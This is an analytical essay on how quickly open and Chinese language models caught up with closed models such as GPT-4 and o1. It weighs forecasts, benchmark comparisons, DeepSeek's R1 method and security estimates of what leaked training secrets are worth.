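| Be as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% |
| Match or beat GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks by the end of 2024 | 91% |
| Come within 1% of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by the end of 2024 | 83% |
| Beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 in 2024, by general recognition | 76% |
| Be equivalent to GPT-4 by the end of 2025 | 82% |

The price for the end of 2025 was lower than the prices of 83% and 91% for the end of 2024, which would be inconsistent if all the markets had concerned the same event. (The 91% is the sum of the prices for each period up to the end of 2024.) Different rules and thin trading probably explain the mismatch.

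Traders correctly expected a match after June but before the end of the year. In the comments on another market, a trader had shared the news that Meta was training Llama 3 and planned to have computing power equal to almost 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024. Anyone who read that could predict a match without having a view on OpenAI's secrets.

### Which GPT-4, and how open?

Manifold's market *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* by the end of 2024 used AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. An open model had to come within 1% of GPT-4's win rate, and the rule allowed any judge, so a model could pass by doing well with the most favourable one. Traders also asked which version of GPT-4 counted. One bought Yes, arguing that Nvidia's Nemotron had already matched the original.

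Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* had a more precise rule. An open model had to score 86.4%, GPT-4's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The rule did not specify whether a score would count if the model's training data contained test questions, a problem called contamination. A trader pointed out that a model with 13 billion parameters had technically already reached the required score this way.

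The market's creator counted a model as open if people outside the organisation could get its weights, even if hackers had stolen them, because the question was meant to be about misuse. This definition makes the market a poor test of whether matching GPT-4 depended on secret methods. If thieves had posted GPT-4's weights online, the market would have resolved Yes without anyone learning how to train such a model. The AlpacaEval market would also have resolved Yes if OpenAI had released GPT-4 itself.

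The market that relied on general recognition, Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, had 73 traders and ended with no result. It required an open model to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on a number of benchmarks that the creator promised to specify later. It also required a consensus among researchers and a freely available codebase. After Llama 3.1 405B came out, traders argued about whether it qualified. One asked what the codebase of a language model was, and added that no company could meet the rule if it covered training data, because copyright prevents publication. The creator had apparently stopped replying.

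Whether an open model matched GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena depended on the threshold. In Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating*, 40 traders put the chance of this happening on the site by the end of 2024 at 94%. Surpassing the Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, of any one version of GPT-4 was enough. *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2024) reported that Cohere's open-weight model Command R+ had done so by April 2024.

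Forecasters doubted, however, that an open model would take first place. In Metaculus' *Will the highest Elo LLM on Chatbot Arena be non-proprietary during 2024?*, 38 forecasters put the chance at 0.1%. Even after Llama 3.1 405B was released, the 28 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a Llama model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) gave a Llama model an 18% chance of leading at the end of September, and none did.

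In *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s*, published in January, Lambert (2024) expected open models to match the scores in the GPT-4 report that year, but he distinguished those scores from how models compare when people use them.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model settled most of these questions, though the resolutions did not always strictly follow the rules. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required the model to beat GPT-4's average score on three tests by the end of 2024.

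| Test | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | not reported |

Meta gave no HellaSwag score, probably because of contamination. Llama would have needed more than 92.5% on that test to beat GPT-4's average of 92.7%. The other scores were not strictly comparable either, because GPT-4 had seen a few worked examples before answering and Llama had not. The creator resolved the market as Yes anyway, citing the two available scores and Llama's higher Chatbot Arena rating. The decision was reasonable, but it required judgment even though the rule had looked purely numerical.

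Sernau correctly predicted that an open model would catch up with GPT-4, but he was mostly wrong about how. He expected progress to come from many people improving small models, and called retraining from scratch "the hard path". Meta instead trained a very large model from scratch, using an enormous number of chips. Patel and Wong came closer, since they had named Meta a year earlier as one of the companies able to do it.

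Meta also did not use the design described in the leaks. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every word, whereas the leaked GPT-4 design uses two active experts with about 222 billion between them. Patel and Wong had explained OpenAI's design mainly as a way to serve a huge model quickly and cheaply. By their account, the secret design did more to reduce OpenAI's running costs than to raise the performance it could reach.

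SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek V2, released by another open-weight developer in May 2024, took a twentieth of GPT-4's training computation and was "not so far off in performance". OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 21 months earlier. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, ordinary progress explains a reduction by a factor of about six. DeepSeek apparently achieved a larger reduction, though "not so far off" is too vague to show how much larger. It also described its methods in unusual detail.

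An open equivalent took 16 months to appear for GPT-4, whose method was secret, compared with 23 months for GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published. This doesn't show that secrecy had no effect, because the success of ChatGPT had given Meta a much stronger reason to spend money on a rival. It does suggest that secrecy mattered less than how much a wealthy company wanted to catch up.

### Sixteen months or 71 days

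Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. But on Epoch AI's capability index, a closed model with an equal score had appeared only 71 days before Llama, which would be 13 May, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

Both figures can be right because Llama did better than the original GPT-4. Suppose the original scored 100 on some scale, and GPT-4o and Llama both scored 110. Open models then reached both scores in July 2024, with Llama. Closed models had reached 100 in March 2023, 16 months earlier, and 110 in May 2024, 71 days earlier. The two lags differ by the 14 months OpenAI took to get from 100 to 110. If another open model had scored exactly 100 in January 2024, the first lag would have fallen to ten months and the second would not have changed.

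The security researcher Nicholas Carlini defined the lag in the second way for a forecasting question, which a user copied as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*. This definition measures how far the best open model trails the earliest closed model that matched it. But Carlini gave the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B as about two years, which is too long even when measured the first way, unless the count starts in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

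The 16-month figure is more relevant to the secrets behind the original GPT-4. Those secrets account for at most 16 months of the delay between GPT-4's release and an open equivalent, because Meta would have needed time to buy chips and train a model even with full instructions. The 71-day figure measures how far Meta trailed the best closed models on sale by the summer of 2024.

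## 2024 to January 2025: The prediction that secrecy would leave open models behind

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that open models would soon fall far behind. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about seven weeks later. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, but wrote that the essay drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", so his numbers are one well-placed person's estimates.

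### Aschenbrenner's argument

Until about 2022, AI companies published nearly everything. Papers explained how to build a good language model by training a very large neural network on internet text, and they described many of the refinements. Aschenbrenner thought this was why open models were "pretty good" in 2024, and why differences between companies depended mostly on money and chips. But in *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security, he argued that nearly all progress in frontier algorithms now happened inside the leading companies, which no longer published it. He expected open and closed models to diverge sharply over "the next couple years".

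Another chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, gives the rate of progress behind this prediction. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. If a company keeps t years of such progress to itself, its compute multiplier over everyone else is

M = 10^(0.5t)

Two years of exclusive progress give a multiplier of 10, and four years give 100. Aschenbrenner estimated that American companies' secrets would be worth a multiplier of 10 to 100 if the companies defended them. A somewhat shorter lead could be enough, because he also expected gains from techniques that help a model use abilities it already has. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips had raised the cost of computation for Chinese companies perhaps threefold.

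The multiplier depends heavily on how long methods stay secret. If rivals rediscover everything within six months, the formula gives only 1.8. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, partly because of what he called the "data wall". Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used crawl of the web contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. To keep improving, companies would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on text that models write themselves, which they would not publish. A company that found such a method could get well ahead of its closed competitors too, and he thought open developers would have "a much harder time competing".

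Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets if they tried, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know how a breakthrough works in detail. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He also recalled that Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite could serve as a moderator in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to correct them, chose heavy water. Aschenbrenner believed this choice doomed their bomb project. Secrecy can thus delay a rival or lead it to commit to the wrong approach.

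However, Aschenbrenner did not expect companies to protect their secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. This makes the forecast hard to score. If a Chinese company kept up, he could say it had stolen or overheard the methods, which he considered the most likely way for China to stay competitive. His view of how much secrets are worth would be undermined only if a rival soon found an important method independently.

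### Epoch AI's estimate of a year

In November 2024, Epoch AI published a study comparing open and closed models by their benchmark scores and training computation. Ben Cottier, who had written the GPT-3 case studies, led the study and told TIME that the best open model was on a par with closed models but "with a lag of about one year". One example was the 16 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

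Aschenbrenner expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, but Epoch AI thought it could shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. This forecast depended on one company's plans, and it implied that a company with a great many chips could close much of the gap even if no one published the leaders' methods.

The estimate of a year depends on the method. Epoch AI later used the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate an average lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, a period that overlaps with the one in the 2024 study (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The choice of starting point also matters, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

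Some people nevertheless took the one-year figure as evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction. An essay on the forum LessWrong that criticized scenarios like "AI 2027" for leaving out open models, for example, cited the figure and described his prediction as "not holding up well so far". But a single estimate of the lag can't show whether the lag is growing, and Epoch AI's study appeared only five months into the "couple years" that Aschenbrenner had allowed.

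### o1 and the attempts to copy it

OpenAI's o1 models provided a better test of this prediction. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Aschenbrenner had described such a model in June. Models of the time could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He guessed that letting a model think 10,000 times longer might be worth as much as 1,000 times more pretraining computation, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also thought that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors. This was a good prediction of o1, but it fits poorly with his argument about secrecy. Although a small change with a huge effect is very valuable to whoever finds it first, it is also the kind of change that others can find.

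OpenAI published no technical report on o1, but its announcement said that the model was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and the general kind of training involved, but not which problems OpenAI had used, how it had scored the answers or whether the model searched through alternatives.

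Outsiders immediately began guessing how o1 worked. One of the earliest attempts, g1, prompted an existing model to reflect and propose several solutions. In October, a team of academics wrote in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) that matching o1 was not their main goal, because it would be "extremely challenging" with so little information and so few resources. They used tree search, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning, and turned the results into training examples that contained mistakes followed by corrections. With 327 examples, their method beat conventional training by more than 8% on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

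In its next paper, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the team took a shortcut by distilling o1 itself, using long solutions obtained from OpenAI's service. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics, but the team had still not learned how OpenAI trained o1. The researchers were uneasy about this success and put the question "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson" in their subtitle.

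In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) offered a roadmap of four components, including search, for reproducing o1. It also listed similar models from several companies, including Alibaba's QwQ and an early version of DeepSeek-R1, and noted that none of these companies had disclosed its techniques. DeepSeek had released that early version in November, only about two months after o1-preview.

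### What forecasters expected

Few people made dated forecasts about an open equivalent of o1. The earliest surviving one with a number is the Manifold market *By the end of Q3 2025 will an open source model beat OpenAI's o1*. A copy saved on 20 September 2024, eight days after o1-preview came out, shows a 76% chance that by 30 September 2025 an open model licensed for commercial use would beat o1-preview or o1 on at least two widely recognised benchmarks. R1 met the performance condition eight months early, which would give the forecast a good Brier score of about 0.06. But only three people seem to have traded, so this was hardly a crowd's judgment.

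A similar market, Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat o1*, had a deadline of 31 March. One trader pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B already beat o1-preview on two benchmarks, which would have met the original rule on the first day. The creator then limited the test to benchmarks where o1-preview was ahead. Others complained that they had bet on o1 before the creator changed the target to o1-preview, a weaker model.

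The most prominent forecast appeared in *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), published on 10 October. The report is an annual review of the field by Nathan Benaich and the investment firm Air Street Capital, and it ends with ten predictions for the following year. One of these, given without a probability, was that an open-source alternative would surpass o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks".

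The same report, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), had described o1 as a setback for OpenAI's competitors and said that they had seemed to close the gap, "but it was not to last". Benaich therefore believed both that an undisclosed method had restored OpenAI's lead and that an open developer would erase the lead on reasoning within a year.

Other forecasters were less optimistic about open models and Chinese models. Rob Toews, an investor at Radical Ventures, had predicted that the best closed models would stay ahead of the best open ones by a meaningful margin in 2024, and at the end of the year he judged that he had been right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a large language model built by a Chinese organisation, open or not, would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months. The crowd's final forecast was 30%. R1 took third place on 23 January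 2025, which gave the crowd a poor Brier score of 0.49.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Its licence let anyone use the weights and train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an account in an AI newsletter. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but kept the training data private.

The central experiment was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, a model it had released in December, and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. In the simplest case, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

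A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model writes 16 answers and four are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model gradually learns to write reasoning that tends to end in a right answer, without seeing any worked examples from people. As training went on, it wrote longer solutions and began to go back over its own steps.

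This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made the final R1 by first training the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternating reinforcement learning with further training on selected outputs. DeepSeek had published the formula for comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

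DeepSeek also reported that it had tried tree search and a system that graded each step of the reasoning, and that neither had worked well enough to keep. Academic groups had spent much of the autumn on tree search. Like the German physicists in Aschenbrenner's story, they had lost time because they didn't know a result that someone else already had, though in this case the correction came within four months.

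The table gives scores from DeepSeek's paper for V3, R1 and the full o1.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |

*AI predictions for 2027*, the State of AI Report's scorecard, counts the report's prediction as a hit because of R1's leads on the first three tests. "Surpasses" is generous, and it would be fairer to say that R1 drew level with o1 on mathematics and coding. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead there amounts to less than a fifth of a problem. The other two tests have 500 items each, and R1 leads by four or five problems on one and one or two repairs on the other. According to *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*,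 also from the State of AI Report, o1 kept an edge elsewhere.

It was still a good forecast. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* ranks it as the most difficult of the report's correct predictions. It was specific, it went against the view that o1 had put OpenAI too far ahead for others to catch up, and it came true in just over three months. But the forecasters grade their own predictions, and only 33 of the 69 they have graded since 2018 were correct.

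Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is unusually informative about undisclosed techniques, because both models have the same base and R1 adds a reasoning method that OpenAI had kept to itself four months earlier. The method doubled the AIME score, and the true effect was probably larger, since DeepSeek had already used an early R1 to improve V3. It helped much less on software repairs, adding only seven points.

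### Had DeepSeek found OpenAI's method?

Little is public about how OpenAI trained o1, so outsiders cannot compare its method with R1's step by step. The best evidence is a post that Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote a week after R1's release. He congratulated DeepSeek and said it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, and the word "independently" is hard to reconcile with a leak. He wrote "some", so DeepSeek may have missed other ideas.

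Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a paper on the same day as DeepSeek, describing a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5 that also didn't use tree search. If two companies found the same solution at the same time, any strong team that knew a solution existed could probably have found it too.

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation could have improved the V3 base or supplied some of the readable examples. But it is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's gains during training, because the rewards came from checking answers and OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning.

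### 130 days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that R1 was 130 days behind closed models when it came out. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale, and counted from the release of the first closed model to reach R1's score. R1 came out on 20 January, 130 days after OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September. The 71-day figure for Llama 3.1 405B also comes from the Artificial Analysis index, not Epoch AI's.

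By this measure, R1 had at most matched o1-preview, but in DeepSeek's table it roughly matched the full o1, which was only 46 days old. The results differ because they come from different tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and found that R1 had still not fully caught up.

The lag had also looked much worse shortly before R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that, on another index from Artificial Analysis, open models were furthest behind in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier. Anyone who checked the lag at the end of December could have concluded that Aschenbrenner was right, but DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later.

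OpenAI had the method well before it released o1-preview. Journalists reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning through a project called Q*, and Reuters later linked that project to the work that became o1. If the reports were right and Q* already contained the essential idea, OpenAI kept it to itself for at least 14 months. But competitors had only rumours to go on for most of that time, and they needed about four months to reproduce the method once OpenAI began selling a reasoning model.

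### What R1 did to the prediction

R1 is strong evidence against one part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He had named reinforcement learning as one of the methods that would get companies past the data wall and leave open developers struggling. The first major method of this kind to reach the market was undisclosed. A Chinese company working under export controls published it 130 days later, even though the leading companies were supposed to be years ahead.

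Copying became even cheaper after DeepSeek published R1. A commenter on the LessWrong essay wrote that reasoning had turned out to be "surprisingly easy" and that people had cloned it within months, sometimes for less than $5,000. The commenter cited DeepScaleR, a small model that cost about $4,500 to train and was good at little besides high school mathematics. Its developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the low price depended on work DeepSeek had given away and doesn't show what it would have cost to rediscover OpenAI's method.

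But o1's method was easy for competitors to rediscover, because selling the model revealed that the approach worked, and mathematics and programming supply plenty of problems with checkable answers. Competitors get no such clues about a better way of filtering pretraining data or a more efficient architecture. Aschenbrenner expected his multiplier of 10 to 100 to come from many such improvements accumulating over years. A single rediscovery after four months doesn't show how many of them DeepSeek had matched, and differences in computation between R1 and o1 could have hidden a gap in either direction.

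By the time R1 caught up with OpenAI's method, OpenAI was already using an improved version. It had announced o3 on 20 December, a month before R1, and claimed large advances in mathematics, reasoning and coding, as Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* notes.

Aschenbrenner's "couple years" ran until about the middle of 2026, and his larger claims were about breakthroughs that nobody had made yet. *How far behind are open models?*, a later comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when R1 was released.

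## 2025: Security experts, scenario writers and company leaders value the secrets

Aschenbrenner had predicted that the leading American companies' key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In 2025 several people tried to work out how much there was to leak, how many employees knew it and what it would take to protect it. They looked at undisclosed techniques more directly than forecasters betting on open models had. But they focused mostly on theft, and hardly anyone quantified the techniques' value.

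### Ten kilobytes a month

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research by 2027 while a Chinese company races an American one. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how well each side would protect its model weights and methods.

To measure the theft of methods, Dean imagined ranking everything a company had learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes, as code or plain language. That is about 1,700 words, or perhaps 250 lines of code. A company counts as secure against a class of attacker if there is a 95% chance that the attacker would get no more than one of the ten kilobytes. The classes come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and range from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the most capable states, which might spend $1 billion on a single operation.

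The unit is tiny because methods are so much more compact than models. Dean compared one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and called the difference about a millionfold. (Those two figures actually differ by a factor of two billion.)

The unit measures how much information leaks, but not what the information is worth. Every month has a most useful 10 kilobytes, even if nobody discovered anything important. The value may also be spread very unevenly within those 10 kilobytes. For example, the formula DeepSeek used to compare answers within a group fits on one line. If one kilobyte holds the only important idea, that kilobyte can leak and the company will still count as secure.

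Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, and that this number would rise to about 2,000 through 2026. Dean assumed that 0.5% of these employees, or about five people, were passing information to the other side, rising to 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026. These rates drew on the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project. Dean expected the company to cut the number of employees with access to 200 and then 100 during 2027, once AI systems did most of the research.

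Some of these estimates draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. By Dean's reading, respondents strongly agreed about whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean took as a sign that current security fell far short of preventing such a theft. They also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach the highest level of security, and considered it plausible that even a closely watched group of 200 employees would include a spy or someone under coercion. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. The polls covered whether someone could steal a model or a secret, not how much a rival would gain from it.

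### The six-month forecast

Dean expected Chinese developers to stay about six months behind American companies' internal capabilities until early 2027, when, in the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model.

Dean's forecast of a six-month lead is hard to reconcile with 20 informants. If that many people with access to the best ideas were passing them on, Chinese developers would soon know much of what mattered. The American lead might persist because Chinese developers need months to turn the ideas into a model, or because it comes mostly from things a spy can't pass on, such as chips. Either way, Dean expected the six-month lead to remain while secrets were leaking. The lead could be much longer if they stayed secret, so the forecast doesn't show how valuable the secrets are.

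Dean's forecast has held up fairly well. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. American companies built every frontier model in that period. But Dean wrote that the lead would "still" be around six months in 2026, so he was mainly predicting that it would not change.

Individual models show how imprecise such a comparison is. These are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with their ranges of uncertainty.

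| Model | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

The point estimates put both Chinese models behind o3, even seven and a half months after o3's release, but the ranges overlap so much that Qwen3-Max may have matched o3 after only five months. A forecast of six months is compatible with both possibilities.

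Dean was also forecasting the distance from what American companies had internally, whereas these dates are for released models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. If the announced model was as good as the released one, Qwen3-Max lagged by at least nine months rather than at least five. Six months may have been too short by Dean's measure.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that open Chinese models are three to six months behind, and reports that DeepSeek acknowledged such a gap when it released V4. A developer has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the admission is some evidence that the gap is real.

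The seven-month average is longer than the three- or four-month gap between open and closed models, even though the best open models now come from China. This is partly because Meta, an American company, had the best open model for part of the period. A forecast about China can therefore have a different outcome from one about open models.

Dean also expected Chinese companies to keep sharing their methods until they approached the frontier, because before then they had little to give away. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service, but it scored almost exactly the same as a model whose weights Alibaba had released in July. So at the end of 2025, Chinese companies' closed models were not yet much better than their open ones.

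### RAND's workshop

In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for their RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed remotely in their own time. Two weeks beforehand, the organisers sent participants definitions and asked them to rate how feasible various kinds of theft would be for each class of attacker and how well protective measures would work. The ratings helped set the agenda. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and promised all participants that it would not attribute their remarks.

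Most of the panel were security experts. Four were security engineers, four led security teams, and others specialised in hardware or in spies and informants. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. This panel can judge how secrets get out, but is poorly placed to judge how much a new training method improves a model.

For each kind of theft, the experts gave a yes-or-no rating. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these answers, converted them to a five-point scale and did the same for protective measures. They then compared the two results to get a "gap score", which showed where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong. Suppose 16 of 20 experts think an attacker could carry out a certain theft and ten think the proposed protection would stop it. If 1 means that nobody said yes and 5 means that everyone did, the scores are

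1 + 4 × (16 / 20) = 4.2 for the attacker

1 + 4 × (10 / 20) = 3.0 for the protection

and the gap is 1.2, so the protection needs strengthening.

A score like 4.2 reflects how many experts agreed that the theft was possible, not how feasible they thought it was. If all 20 thought a theft was just barely possible, it would get a 5. The panel was also so small that two people changing their minds would move a score by 0.4. The procedure had no equivalent of the calibration questions in Cooke's classical model, so the least accurate expert counted as much as the most accurate.

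Participants agreed that insiders were among the greatest risks, and that a company should divide its secrets into compartments so that few people know all of them. They also largely agreed on what the two lowest levels of security should include.

The experts disagreed about expensive physical protections, such as shielded buildings. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against foreign states. The sharpest disagreements were about measures that would slow down research. Both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would have substantial drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a particular company.

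That depends on what the secrets are worth, which the workshop did not estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they did not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight, and they leave each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive. They cite Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach, but that forecast is in kilobytes and doesn't estimate what the secrets are worth either.

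Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what makes an insight valuable. Stealing a model's weights provides one model that works immediately, whereas a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training method in every later model. In their example, a rival who had learned reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each of its own models much more useful. So the same secret can be worth a great deal to a large company and almost nothing to a small one, unless the small one sells it.

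They also compare the contributions of algorithms and computation. Better algorithms have raised effective compute about threefold a year, while the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together these give a 15-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the part due to algorithms is

ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41

or about 40% of the growth. This includes published methods, so the part due to any one company's secrets must be smaller.

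Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate what good methods can do. They write that V3 and R1 competed with leading American models while using roughly a tenth of the computation and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. The size of the saving is uncertain. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example also concerns methods that DeepSeek largely published, not American companies' secrets.

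### A hundred million dollars in a few lines

The best-known estimate of what a secret is worth comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had earlier helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. The Singju Post published the transcript as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

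The figure could refer to what a secret cost to discover, what it saves or what it earns. If it refers to savings on computation, it can be converted into a compute multiplier. A company that would otherwise spend B dollars on training saves $100 million when the multiplier is

M = B / (B − $100 million)

| Training cost without the secret | Multiplier that saves $100 million |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 2.0 |
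| $1 billion | 1.11 |
| $10 billion | 1.01 |

For a company with a $10 billion training budget, a "$100 million secret" could be a trick that saves 1% of the computation. A smaller rival would gain far less by stealing it. Even a secret with a multiplier of 1.11 would save a developer spending $50 million only about $5 million. The $100 million price is compatible with secrets that hardly affect who leads, and equally with large effects if a company has dozens of such secrets and their savings multiply.

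Unlike most people who have commented on this, Amodei knows what his own company's secrets are. But he also benefits if they seem valuable, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and investors will pay more for a company whose methods are hard to copy. He was also calling for government help against espionage and strict controls on chip exports to China. His admission that thieves may be succeeding is less flattering to the company, though it supports the case for government help.

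Anthropic puts more weight on chips in a policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, calling computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. It describes Chinese companies as "not far behind" in model intelligence and attributes the lead in computing power to American and allied innovation and to export controls. The two positions are consistent, because a secret can be worth $100 million to a company that spends billions on computation. Both also support policies Anthropic favours.

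How well companies protect their secrets also suggests how much they value them. Dean thought that an amateurish attempt costing about $5,000 might steal important insights from an American company, and did not expect security to improve much before 2027. If secrets worth $100 million are that poorly protected, their owners are either careless or have decided that secrecy would harm them more than theft. The second explanation is plausible, because researchers work faster when they can talk freely to colleagues. A company may also protect its secrets less than a government would like, because much of the harm from a leak to a foreign state falls on other people.

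### What larger panels asked

There seems to be no published survey that asks researchers directly what the secrets are worth. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about who would have frontier AI capabilities in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, report that almost all of them considered the future of these capabilities highly uncertain. Predictions about who will have them could rest on chips, money or regulation as easily as on secret methods.

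The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would be a good place to ask how much frontier AI depends on undisclosed techniques. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a three-year project (*Introducing LEAP*). The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. Members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) also answer. Panelists give numbers and explain their reasoning, and the organisers can score many of the forecasts later.

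LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* include no question about secrets or about open or Chinese models catching up. The closest question was about top AI companies' market value per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. Investors are paying partly for secret methods, but also for customers, chips and expected growth. The median expert also expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

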